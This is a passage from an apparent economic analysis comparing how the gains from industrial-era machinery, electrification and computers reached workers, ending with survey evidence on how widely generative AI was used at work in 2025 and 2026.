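Allen agrees that wages would not have lagged without population growth, but he argues that it cannot explain the lag by itself, because population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages rose strongly. He also rejects the related theory that surplus farm workers held industrial wages down. Only 36 percent of the workforce was in agriculture in 1801, compared with 75 to 80 percent in the poor countries for which the economist W. Arthur Lewis devised that theory.

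The population explanation weakens the use of Britain as evidence for a slow path. The population would have grown whatever the pace of mechanisation, and slower progress would have meant lower wages. Rich countries today have no comparable surge in births. But in Allen's model, better technology strains the capital stock just as extra people do, and AI that can do a whole job is closer to an extra worker than a power loom was.

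### War, harvests and the price of bread

Britain was at war with France for most of 1793 to 1815, and the war and bad harvests made food expensive. In 1815 Parliament passed a new Corn Law, which restricted grain imports and kept food prices up until its repeal in 1846. Allen sets these events aside, along with the cheap American grain that arrived after 1870, because his model tracks wages well without them.

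That is a weak reason to dismiss them, because Allen's model contains a single product, so bread cannot become expensive while cloth becomes cheap. Crafts finds that between 1800 and 1830 the real product wage grew by 0.59 percent a year and the real consumption wage by only 0.15 percent. If Crafts is right, relative prices explain much of the lag in living standards, and food was the largest item in a worker's budget.

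Judging by the timing, the war and the Corn Laws played a limited role. Crafts's index of the consumption wage, which starts at 100 in 1770, stood at 109.6 in 1810 and only 114.3 in 1830. The war cannot explain the slow growth after it ended in 1815, though the Corn Laws might. But the index rose by 11 percent in the 1830s, while the Corn Laws were still in force, and by 17 percent in the 1840s. Repeal may have helped in the 1840s, but it came too late to start the recovery.

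None of this had much to do with the pace of mechanisation. A Parliament dominated by landowners restricted grain imports, and a lower tariff could have made workers' food cheaper with the same machines. A longer transition also exposes low-paid workers to more wars and bad harvests before the gains reach them.

### The handloom weavers

National averages don't show what happened to people whose work machines took over. Handloom weavers did very well at first, because spinning machines made yarn cheap and abundant, and weavers were needed to turn it into cloth. In the 1780s and 1790s, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce figures for the cotton industry that the statistician George Wood compiled in 1910, with pay in old pence (twelve to the shilling).

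| Year | Handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers | Handloom weaver's weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | 240 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 99 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 | 75 (in 1830) |
| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 | – |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 | – |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 | – |

Weavers' pay collapsed long before the trade shrank. Between 1806 and 1820 it fell by 59 percent while the number of weavers rose by 30 percent. Near Colne, in Lancashire, a weaving family of six earned 52 shillings a week in 1814 and 12 shillings in 1833. After rent and loom upkeep, the family had nearly 47 shillings left for food and everything else in 1814 and less than 8 in 1833. Parliament collected much of the evidence after weavers had petitioned it for help, so the weavers had a reason to exaggerate. But observers with no sympathy for them reported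 the same decline.

Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse in handloom weavers' pay mainly to the power loom, but the dates only partly support this. In 1820 Britain had about 14,000 power looms, and factories employed only 11,000 weavers. In the first decade of the century a power loom was hardly faster than a handloom. By the mid-1820s it was up to seven and a half times as fast, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000 of them. Power looms can explain why weavers' pay never recovered, but much of the fall before 1820 probably came from an oversupply of weavers. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so thousands of people, including former spinners, had crowded into it during the good years.

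The weavers are a direct test of the argument that a slow decline lets a trade shrink through retirement, at roughly one worker in forty a year. If newcomers had stopped taking up the handloom in 1806, the trade would have disappeared by 1846. Instead, the number of weavers grew until 1820 and stayed at its peak until 1831. It then fell by five sixths in nineteen years, whereas retirement at that rate would have removed about half.

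Weavers stayed in the trade, and others joined them, largely because they could find no better work. Acemoglu and Johnson note that no other industry in Lancashire was booming and that cotton factories hired few people before the 1820s. Machines had already taken over most spinning. When factories did hire, they preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Many weavers also refused factory work because they would have lost control of their day. E. P. Thompson wrote that they resisted the power-loom sheds "until poverty broke down all defences."

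### Bargaining power and the law

In a speech to Parliament in 1819, the economist David Ricardo denied that machines reduced the need for workers. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* saying he had changed his mind. He had heard the opposing argument from John Barton in 1817 and rejected it, so Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that events persuaded him. Ricardo joined a parliamentary committee on poor relief in 1819. That August, troops broke up a huge meeting for political reform in Manchester, where weavers' anger about pay was an important cause of the unrest.

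The link between the weavers and Ricardo's change of mind is an inference. Acemoglu and Johnson say only that he likely changed his mind after witnessing the collapse of weavers' living standards, but the MIT Stone Center (2026), applying the episode to AI, states this as fact. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues read the new chapter more optimistically. They think Ricardo still expected higher productivity to increase saving and, eventually, demand for labour, which is close to Allen's model.

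Acemoglu and Johnson's own explanation begins with the difference between average and marginal productivity. Average productivity is output per worker, while marginal productivity is the output one more worker would add, which is what an employer will pay for. When a boy minding two power looms can produce as much as fifteen cottage weavers, average productivity rises sharply, but the mill may have little use for another worker. Wages rise only if the industry expands enough to need more workers anyway, or if the technology creates new tasks. New tasks became important with the railways in the 1830s but were not widespread until after about 1850.

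Even then, employers may be able to keep most of the gain. Before 1832, fewer than one in ten British men could vote. The law forbade workers to combine for higher pay, while mill owners had an understanding not to hire anyone who had quit another mill nearby. Cotton manufacturing was one of the most productive industries in the world, yet real pay in its factories barely rose between about 1820 and 1850. Workers' lack of power could explain this, but so could the plentiful supply of women and children who had few other ways to earn money.

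If wages lagged because workers lacked power, wages should have recovered after workers gained some. The table shows Crafts's index of the real consumption wage, averaged over the five years around each date, beside the main legal changes that followed.

| Year | Real consumption wage (1770 = 100) | Changes in the law before the next date |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 109.3 | Ban on unions renewed (1800) |
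| 1810 | 109.6 | New Corn Law (1815) |
| 1820 | 111.6 | Repeal of the ban on unions (1824), with new limits on strikes (1825) |
| 1830 | 114.3 | Votes for more middle-class men (1832); limits on children's hours in textile mills (1833) |
| 1840 | 127.1 | Ban on women and young children working underground (1842); repeal of the Corn Laws (1846); ten-hour day for women and teenagers in textile mills (1847) |
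| 1850 | 148.9 | – |
| 1860 | 154.7 | Votes for many urban working men (1867); state-supported local schools (1870); secure legal status for unions (1871); peaceful picketing (1875); compulsory schooling (1880); votes for many rural working men (1884) |

The real consumption wage rose by 30 percent between 1830 and 1850. The laws that did most for workers came later, so they cannot have started this rise. Parliament repealed the ban on unions early enough, in 1824, but unions' legal position remained weak for decades. The early Factory Acts protected children and shortened hours, which improved lives but did not raise a family's weekly income. Schooling does not fit the timing either, since Allen finds little increase in literacy or schooling during the industrial revolution.

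Reform fits the later period better. By Allen's estimates, wages grew faster than output per worker between 1860 and 1900, so workers were regaining their share of income as they gained votes and unions. But in the same decades cheap American grain arrived, and enough capital accumulated for wages to rise in Allen's model. Nobody has cleanly separated the effects of reform, grain and capital. The dates of laws are also an imperfect measure of workers' power, because unions bargained and governments feared riots well before 1871.

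Frey also makes politics central in *The Technology Trap*, but he focuses more on why Britain adopted the machines at all. He argues that workers resist machines that replace them, and that earlier rulers often blocked them for fear of unrest. The British government instead sided with manufacturers, and in 1812, during the Luddite attacks on machinery, Parliament made it a capital offence to break the frames used for knitting stockings. Resistance continued in the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830 to 1832, when farm labourers attacked the threshing machines that had taken away their winter earnings.

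Frey thinks workers' weakness helps explain both why Britain industrialised and why so many people suffered as a result. He suggests that stronger workers might have delayed the machines. Acemoglu and Johnson think stronger workers could have won better terms, because owners could have designed machines and run factories differently. We can't tell from British history which view is right, because workers had so little power while the machines were spreading.

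Either way, extra time did little for workers until they could use it. Most urban working men could not vote until 1867, almost a century after James Watt patented his steam engine. Kishtainy notes that governments today have policy tools that did not exist in the early nineteenth century, though they still need the political will to use them.

### A slow average and a fast collapse

Total factor productivity (TFP) grew slowly during the industrial revolution. Crafts estimates that it grew by 0.32 percent a year between 1770 and 1800, 0.38 percent between 1800 and 1830, and 0.64 percent between 1830 and 1860. A second method, based on wages, profits and rents, gives somewhat higher figures, though still below 1 percent. Wages lagged anyway, which suggests that slow growth is not enough to protect workers.

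It did not, partly because one trade can change very fast while the national average changes slowly. Textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4 percent of British workers even in 1851, so rapid change in those industries barely moved the national figure. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, it took 2,000 hours with the spinning machine of 1780 and 300 hours by about 1795.

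Nearly all hand spinners were women and children. One handloom could keep as many as ten of them busy, according to the economic historian Joyce Burnette. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* estimates that hand spinning employed about 700,000 people in 1770, or 8 percent of the British population. Textile factories employed less than 1 percent of the population in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

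Schneider's evidence from outside the weaving districts contradicts an older history, quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson, in which expanding trade soon absorbed anyone who lost work in spinning. That account may be true of the weaving districts. Schneider compared the writer Arthur Young's descriptions of places around 1770 with the same places' replies to a government survey of 1834. Women could find work in all of them around 1770, though in one it was scarce or irregular. By 1834, half reported little or irregular work for women, and none mentioned spinning. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied to the survey, 14 percent had no work for women.

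Schneider cannot calculate an unemployment rate because nobody collected the data. Several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked, but farms were also hiring fewer people by the 1830s, so it was not the only cause of unemployment. He acknowledges that spinning was an extreme case, since few inventions have affected such a large occupation or raised its productivity more than a hundredfold.

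Even after sixty years, many of these places lacked other work for women. *Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) explains why. Hand spinners lived all over the country, whereas the mills clustered first beside fast rivers and then in northern towns. A farm labourer's wife in East Anglia could not take a mill job in Lancashire unless the whole family moved, and the mills had few jobs for her husband. In 1780 Parliament investigated the distress in Lancashire but did nothing. A pamphlet that year proposed taxing the machines, which Schneider thinks may have been the first proposed tax on automation.

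Most wage series don't include these losses, because a household could lose a spinner's earnings while the husband's wage, and so the national average, stayed the same.

Slow growth also left little money to compensate anyone. TFP growth equals the growth of wages, profit rates and rents, each weighted by its share of national income. Crafts estimates it at 0.38 or 0.54 percent a year between 1800 and 1830, depending on the method. With labour's share at 60 percent, the real product wage could have grown by 0.63 to 0.9 percent a year if profit rates and rents had been frozen. He estimates that it actually grew by 0.59 percent a year, so the freeze would have raised wages by at most about a tenth over thirty years. Allen's figures imply a larger possible gain, because they combine faster TFP growth in that period with stagnant real wages.

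## Did later technologies spread their gains faster or more evenly?

Most later technologies reached people sooner than steam had, but their gains did not always spread more evenly. American factories took about forty years to benefit much from electricity, and wages then jumped for reasons that had little to do with electric motors. New inventions came to reach poor countries within years rather than generations, but the gap between how much rich and poor countries used them widened for most of the past two centuries. In the United States, ordinary workers' pay rose with productivity in the decades after 1945, when productivity grew quickly, and lagged behind it after productivity growth slowed.

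### Electric motors in factories built for steam

By 1900, twenty years after the patent on the light bulb, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. These figures come from a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David, which *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT* summarizes. David was trying to explain why productivity had barely responded even though businesses had bought computers in large numbers. In *Computer and Dynamo*, an earlier version of the argument, he compared the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity.

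A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. The first factories to go electric just replaced the engine with a motor, according to *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025). Many then used "group drive", in which each motor turned a separate shaft for a group of related machines. The large gains came only with "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor.

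David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain why unit drive mattered so much. Walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, so owners could build light, single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order work passed through them. Materials moved faster and more reliably. Owners could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

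Owners had good reason to wait, since scrapping a steam-age plant that still worked rarely paid and electricity stayed expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when regional power companies' real prices fell substantially. In the 1920s firms invested heavily in new plants, and electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. TFP in manufacturing, which had grown by less than 1 percent a year for some three decades, grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929.

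Relative to the general price level, industrial workers' hourly wages were also 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier, which means that much of the rise came before the productivity surge or at its very start. David and Wright link the rise most directly to the end of mass immigration from Europe. More than a million people a year had arrived in the decade before 1914, until the war stopped them and Congress then restricted entry by law. But this can't be the whole explanation, because real hourly wages also jumped in Britain and many other countries. David and Wright attribute this wider jump to worldwide inflation and the deflation that followed.

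Higher wages may have raised productivity as well as resulting from it. American employers became choosier about whom they hired, and fewer workers left. A stoppage at one machine could hold up a whole electrified plant, so reliable, long-serving employees were worth more. The gains did not reach everyone. Would-be immigrants lost the chance to earn an American wage, and their loss does not appear in American wage statistics. Total factor productivity in farming rose by only 14 percent over the decade, compared with 76 percent in manufacturing, and most farms had no mains power until the 1930s or later.

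Britain adopted electric power later than the United States but then more quickly. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories used electricity about as much as American ones did. Yet the productivity gain was smaller than in the United States, with total factor productivity in British manufacturing growing by only 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937. Britain had lost export markets and had an overvalued currency for part of that time, but David and Wright also point to training. American high schools supplied workers who could easily learn one new routine after another. In Britain, apprenticeships were declining and no new system of technical education had replaced them.

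### The productivity J-curve

The years of rebuilding can also make productivity look worse than it is. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that a general-purpose technology requires heavy investment that national accounts measure poorly. Statisticians count a new factory building as investment, which is part of national output, but they treat much of what a firm spends on redesigning its procedures or retraining its staff as a running cost.

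The invented bookkeeping firm shows how this distorts the figures. Its ten bookkeepers prepare 1,000 sets of accounts a year, or 100 each. Suppose two of them spend a year working out how to reorganize the office around a new program, and the firm produces only 800 sets. Measured output per worker falls to 80. If the new procedures are worth as much as the 200 missing sets, the staff have produced as much as before, but part of their output is an asset that the figures leave out.

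The next year all ten return to bookkeeping and prepare 1,300 sets. Measured output per worker rises from 80 to 130. Part of the improvement is a return on the previous year's work, but the accounts don't count the new procedures as capital, so measured TFP growth is now too high. Over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 would be 15.9 percent above the official figure if the missing investment connected with computer hardware and software were counted.

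This explains how a useful technology can coincide with poor productivity figures for years, but not who eventually benefits. The new procedures belong to the bookkeeping firm's owner, and the staff who devised them gain only if they can bargain for higher pay or take their knowledge to a rival.

Sytsma reports that Brynjolfsson and other co-authors regard Engels' pause as another example of the delay that follows a general-purpose technology. The comparison may help explain Crafts's puzzle of why British productivity grew so slowly. It helps less with Allen's puzzle of why wages grew more slowly than measured output. If the statistics missed some of what British workers produced, their pay lagged even further behind their true output.

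David and Wright warn against using electrification to predict when a later technology will raise productivity. By the late 1980s, computers had spread through the American economy about as far as electricity had spread through its factories around 1900. American productivity did surge in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and most economists credit information technology. But David and Wright had written in 1999 that the resemblance could show only that it was too early for disappointment, not that a surge must come or when it would.

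### Early arrival and broad use

A technology can arrive in a country decades before most people there use it. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measure arrival and use separately for 25 technologies in 139 countries, from the spindles of the spinning mule (1779) to the internet (1983). The adoption lag is the number of years an invention takes to reach a country. Intensity of use is how much the country then uses it compared with a group of Western countries that includes Japan, after adjusting for differences in income.

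Nobody recorded the first tractor or telephone in every country, so Comin and Mestieri infer the date of arrival from the shape of a curve. Leaving out their adjustments for income and for trends shared by groups of countries, the equation is

**log of use = level + trend × year + curvature × log(years since arrival)**

Use grows steeply just after a technology arrives, then more steadily. If two countries' curves have the same shape but one flattens twenty years later, the technology probably arrived in that country twenty years later. After both curves have flattened, any vertical distance between them is a difference in how intensively the countries use the technology. Comin and Mestieri generally estimate the trend and curvature from the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest records, and apply them to every country. When they let the curvature vary, they could not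 reject a common value in 94 percent of cases. They kept only estimates that were plausible and statistically precise, about 65 percent of the total.

The average lag is 42 years, and the average country uses a technology about 47 percent as intensively as Western countries do. The table gives averages for some of the technologies, with intensity converted from Comin and Mestieri's logarithms.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years | Intensity of use (West = 100) |
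|---|---|---|---|
| Mule spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 69 | 72 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

Adoption lags shortened everywhere, and faster in poorer countries. For each year later that a technology was invented, the lag was about 0.8 percent shorter in Western countries and 1.1 percent shorter elsewhere. But the intensity of use in non-Western countries, relative to the West, fell by about 0.5 percent for each later year of invention. On that trend, non-Western countries would use a technology from 1820 about 55 percent as intensively as the West, and one from 1983 24 percent as intensively.

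The decline appears less regular in the table, where cars and telephones rank lowest, below the internet, although the averages cover different sets of countries. Comin and Mestieri considered a single drop around 1860 but found that a steady trend fits the data better. Either way, the gap is wider for the later technologies than for the earliest ones.

Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri put their estimated trends in adoption lags and intensity of use into a growth model, which reproduces about three quarters of this increase. When they let the lags shorten as they actually did but held intensity at its pre-industrial level, the income ratio in 2000 was almost the same as in 1820. Slow arrival of technologies accounts for about half of the divergence in the nineteenth century, but unequal use drives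 it in the twentieth.

Intensity of use reflects everything that limits how much people use a technology, including missing roads, expensive credit and political resistance. Comin and Mestieri measure the combined effect and don't try to explain it, so their simulation can't show which obstacle a government should remove first.

Countries tend to catch up within any one technology. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, based on about 115 technologies, puts the average rate of convergence at 4 percent a year, which would halve a gap in about seventeen years. But new technologies keep appearing, and each opens a new gap, so a country can be catching up in telephones while falling behind in computers.

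More recent technologies may have broken the pattern. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extend the analysis to 31 technologies, including three generations of mobile network. They find that developing countries used 2G at 110 percent of the intensity of advanced economies, 3G at 98 percent and 4G at 135 percent. They interpret this as leapfrogging, in which countries skip landlines and go straight to mobile phones.

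Fink and colleagues' figures for these networks count everyone who lives within range of a signal, including people who don't own a phone or can't afford a data plan. Average intensity in the same study is only 43 percent for mobile phones and 44 percent for the internet, although those series come from an older dataset. The study provides good evidence that networks now reach poor countries quickly, but much less evidence that people there use them as heavily as people in rich countries.

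### Fast growth and rising pay after 1945

The postwar United States is the strongest case against the idea that gains spread only when change is slow. Productivity grew 3 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, more than doubling output per hour. Baker (2026), in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, emphasizes that this growth caused neither mass unemployment nor rising inequality, and adds that many European countries grew even faster and also shared the gains broadly.

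Baker gives most of the credit to unions, which about a third of American private-sector workers belonged to in the 1950s and 1960s. When output per worker rose, unions could demand higher pay and benefits, and a strike would cost the employer more than at a less productive plant. The federal minimum wage also rose roughly in step with productivity from the late 1930s to 1968, which pushed up pay for people earning somewhat more than the minimum. Unemployment in 1968 was below 4 percent.

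Just over 6 percent of American private-sector workers are now in unions. Baker blames the law for the decline, especially the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which let states ban contracts that require everyone a union represents to pay towards its costs. Most states now have such bans, so workers there can benefit from a union without paying. Penalties for illegally dismissing union organizers are also trivial, which made companies more willing to do it. Canada has a similar economy and culture, but union membership has fallen far less there, so Baker concludes that neither technology nor workers' tastes can explain the American decline.

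The Canadian comparison is good evidence about what weakened unions, but it does not show how much more workers would have earned if unions had been stronger. Showing that would also require comparing Canadian and American wages. The date of Taft-Hartley also complicates the argument, because Congress passed it at the very beginning of the period of shared growth. Its effect must therefore have built up slowly or depended on what states, employers and courts did later.

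Growth could also have helped cause the sharing. When output per hour rises by 3 percent a year, an employer can grant a real pay rise of 2 percent and still increase profits. Sytsma notes that productivity growth slowed sharply across the developed world in the early 1970s and has mostly stayed lower. Economists have blamed the oil shocks, an influx of inexperienced young workers and falling returns on research. The slowdown left less new income to bargain over just as American workers were losing bargaining power.

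### Pay and productivity since 1980

Baker calculates that if the US minimum wage had kept rising with productivity after 1968, it would now be close to $28 an hour, which is more than the median wage (the wage of the worker in the middle). Since the minimum was below the median in 1968, the median wage must have grown more slowly than productivity.

Economists disagree about the size of the gap, largely because they measure pay differently. Some count only wages, while others include benefits such as health insurance and pensions. Some adjust pay for the prices of what workers buy, and others for the prices of what the economy produces, the distinction that divided Allen and Crafts. They also differ on whether to use average pay, which a few very high earners can pull up, or the pay of a typical worker.

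Some invented figures show how much these choices can matter. Over several decades, productivity grows by 60 percent, the prices of what the economy produces double, and consumer prices rise by 120 percent. Before adjusting for inflation, average pay with benefits rises to 3.2 times its starting level, while a typical worker's pay rises to 2.76 times its starting level with benefits and 2.6 times without them.

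| Measure of pay | Prices used | Real growth | Gap with productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, with benefits | Output | 60% | 0 points |
| Average, with benefits | Consumer | 45% | 15 points |
| Typical worker, with benefits | Output | 38% | 22 points |
| Typical worker, with benefits | Consumer | 25% | 35 points |
| Typical worker, wages only | Consumer | 18% | 42 points |

All five rows describe the same economy. Average pay with benefits, adjusted for output prices, is the right measure of whether owners have taken a larger share, and in this example they have not. The gap of 22 points for the typical worker comes entirely from growing inequality between workers. The other 13 points in the fourth row arise because the things workers buy have become more expensive relative to the things they make. That is a real loss of living standards, but not a transfer from workers to shareholders.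 The last row leaves out benefits, so it exaggerates the gap by 7 points.

In the real United States, measuring pay and productivity on the same basis would shrink the gap between them but not remove it. Average pay with benefits, divided by output per worker with the same price index for both, equals labour's share of income. That share had reached a record low before any AI boom, so even average pay has lagged somewhat. If labour's share fell from 65 to 60 percent, for example, average pay would fall about 8 percent behind productivity. Any further lag in a typical worker's pay on the same measure must come from inequality among workers. Baker's comparison of the minimum with the median doesn't separate this inequality from the fall in labour's share, and it leaves out benefits.

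### Automation as a rival explanation

Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo put more of the blame on automation. In their account, new tasks created about as much work as automation removed in the decades after the Second World War. From the 1980s, automation displaced more work and fewer new tasks appeared, so demand for labour grew more slowly than output. People who did routine work in factories and offices lost the most.

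Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, collect evidence on both halves of this argument. For displacement, they compare 84 American industries by their exposure to automation, measured by how many automation patents related to the work people did there. By 1982, an industry one standard deviation more exposed had lost about an extra 5 percent of its 1978 employment at firms that had existed before 1977. By 1998, newer firms in the more exposed industries seemed to have made up some of the loss, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure.

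The evidence on new tasks is contradictory. In Lin's estimates, which Esposito and Zhang cite, the share of employment in newly created kinds of work fell from 8.2 percent in 1990 to 4.4 percent in 2000. In estimates by Autor and colleagues, based on census job titles, it rose from 3.8 to 11.4 percent between the same years. The two sets of estimates start from different lists of occupations. The automation account requires the creation of new work to have weakened in the 1990s, which Lin's estimates support and those of Autor and colleagues contradict.

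Between 1982 and 1998, American firms in their first year added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, far more than existing firms lost. By 1998, firms started since 1978 employed 42 percent of all workers on company payrolls. Job creation was certainly not the main thing missing, since displaced workers as a group had jobs to move into. But new jobs did not guarantee pay that kept up with productivity, which is a difficulty for anyone who expects the movement of workers into new jobs to spread the gains from AI on its own.

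The effects of automation and weak unions are also hard to separate. A firm that can replace its staff with machines has more bargaining power over pay, and a strong union can sometimes influence which machines the firm buys and who operates them. The best test would compare pay in countries that installed the same machines but had different labour laws. Baker's comparison with Canada is a start, but it covers union membership rather than pay.

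### Was slow change necessary or sufficient?

Broad sharing did not require change to be slower than it was in the postwar decades. Baker says that with the right institutions, sharing would be no problem even if AI made productivity grow faster than 3 percent a year, but postwar history can't establish that. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues model, the whole American economy grows by 15 percent a year, and no country has tried to share gains through unions, schools and a minimum wage while growing anywhere near that fast.

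Slow change did not guarantee shared gains either. Computers took decades to show up in American productivity figures, and ordinary workers' pay still lagged. Poor countries had two centuries to make wider use of industrial technology, yet the income gap between them and the West almost quadrupled over that time.

These comparisons are crude because slow national productivity growth can hide very fast change in one trade, as it did for Britain's hand spinners. Whether growth is widespread or confined to a few industries may matter more to workers than the national rate. The economist Arnold Harberger compared broad growth to yeast, which makes the whole loaf rise, and patchy growth to mushrooms, which pop up here and there. David and Wright find broad growth in American manufacturing in the 1920s, when growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, whereas Harberger found patchy growth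 in the 1970s and 1980s. Broad growth would give workers in most industries gains to bargain for, though neither study tests whether it led to more equal pay.

A slower pace may still protect jobs during the transition. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden improvement in AI cuts paid working hours by 4.6 percent at once, because existing firms need time to expand and new ones to start. The same improvement spread over seven years cuts hours by only about a quarter of a percent, and hours recover after about seven years. But the model has a single representative household that does all the work and owns all the firms, so it cannot show how the gains would be divided between workers and owners.

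## How fast is AI spreading through work, and who has gained so far?

Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, has spread among American workers about as fast as the internet did, but the average user spends only about five working hours a week with it. Shareholders of a few technology companies have gained a great deal. It is less clear whether workers have gained. AI helped beginners most in early experiments, but payroll records suggest that employers now hire fewer of them.

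### Many users, few hours

In August 2026, 60.8 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, and 40.5 percent of those with jobs used it at work, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which reports a recurring national survey. Workers spent 5.3 percent of all working hours using it, and it saved them an estimated 2.1 percent. If users work the same hours as other workers, they spend an average of about five hours of a forty-hour week using AI and save about two. They may use the saved time for more work or for longer breaks, so these figures don't show whether the employer or the worker gains.

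Use was higher in May, when 45.2 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 40.7 percent the previous November, and it took up 6.3 percent of working hours, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*. Each round had about 4,500 respondents, so chance alone would rarely produce a fall of nearly five points, though summer holidays or a different mix of respondents might. A short dip has misled people before. In September 2025, a chart from the investment firm Apollo seemed to show large companies using AI less, but Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, redrew it a year later and found their use clearly rising.

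Those company figures come from the US Census Bureau, which asks up to 200,000 businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In the period ending 4 October 2026, 24.6 percent said yes, up from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025, according to a table of the official results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison calculates that an average of 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI across the six surveys to early October, compared with 21 to 24 percent of firms with fewer than 50.

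Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, describe American use as "widespread but shallow". They asked workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they regularly did, and which of those AI helped with. In most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers used AI. Scores based on what AI could do explain between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in use across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers use AI less than the scores predict, perhaps because of privacy rules or modest technical skills, and people with more freedom in how they work tend to use it more. People with nearly identical jobs can use AI very unequally, much as Comin and Mestieri found that countries can with the same technology.

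### Why the surveys disagree

Estimates of American AI use in late 2025 ranged from 18 to 78 percent. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared three surveys, and the table adds a second Census figure from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026).

| Survey | What the percentage counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms using AI, each firm counting equally | 18% |
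| Census Bureau | Firms using AI, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Atlanta Fed, business executives | Firms using AI, weighted by number of employees | 78% |
| Atlanta Fed, business executives | Firms using generative AI, weighted by number of employees | 54% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers using generative AI | 41% |

Weighting firms by their number of workers matters because a few large firms employ most people. If a town has ninety-nine shops with four workers each and a hospital with 600, and only the hospital uses AI, then 1 percent of the town's employers use AI, but they employ 60 percent of its workers. The share of workers who use AI themselves may be smaller, since a single department might account for all of the hospital's use. TechInformed reports that in the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of firms and 56.2 percent of employment.

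Firm size, which TechInformed suggests helps reconcile the 18 percent with the 78 percent, explains only a small part of the gap. Weighting the Census Bureau's answers by employment raises its figure from 18 percent to only 32 percent. The other 46 points must come from differences in the questions, the samples or the people who answer. An executive may know of a project that the person completing a government form does not. In health care, 27.6 percent of businesses told the Census Bureau in early autumn that they used AI and 63.0 percent said they did not, so nearly a tenth gave neither answer.

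Changes in the survey's wording also make the trend hard to read. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out an office that used it only for email. It then asked about any business function, and the share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 10 to 17 percent almost at once. In October 2026 it changed the wording again, to "Super Intelligence or SI", because of a presidential executive order. That change seems to have made little difference so far. Kent Applied's table gives 24.2 percent for the first survey with the new wording and 25.0 percent for the second.

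### Computers, the internet and AI on the same measure

The fairest way to compare AI with earlier technologies is by the share of employed people who used each one at work. Esposito and Zhang count the years from each technology's first usable product, and for AI they use GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019.

| Technology and starting point | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
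| Computers, from the first mass-market PCs in 1977 | 25% after 7 years | 46% after 16 years |
| Internet, from its commercial opening in 1995 | 16% after 2 years | 42% after 6 years |
| Generative AI, from GPT-2 in 2019 | 33% after 5 years | 45% after 7 years |

On this measure, AI has roughly kept pace with the internet and has taken less than half as long as computers to reach the same share of workers. Harvard's tracker shows a bigger lead over personal computers, with AI taking a third of the time. The difference depends largely on the starting date. Computers took about twelve years and AI three and a half if we count from the products that became the standard, the IBM PC in 1981 and ChatGPT in 2022. These dates seem fairer than the earlier ones for GPT-2 and the home computers of 1977, which did little office work at first.

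But these percentages include people who use a technology only occasionally. They don't measure how far firms have reorganized around it, and slow reorganization delayed the gains from electric motors. Most firms have barely begun to reorganize around AI. Among those that use it, 57 percent do so in three or fewer business functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

### Beginners gained most in early experiments

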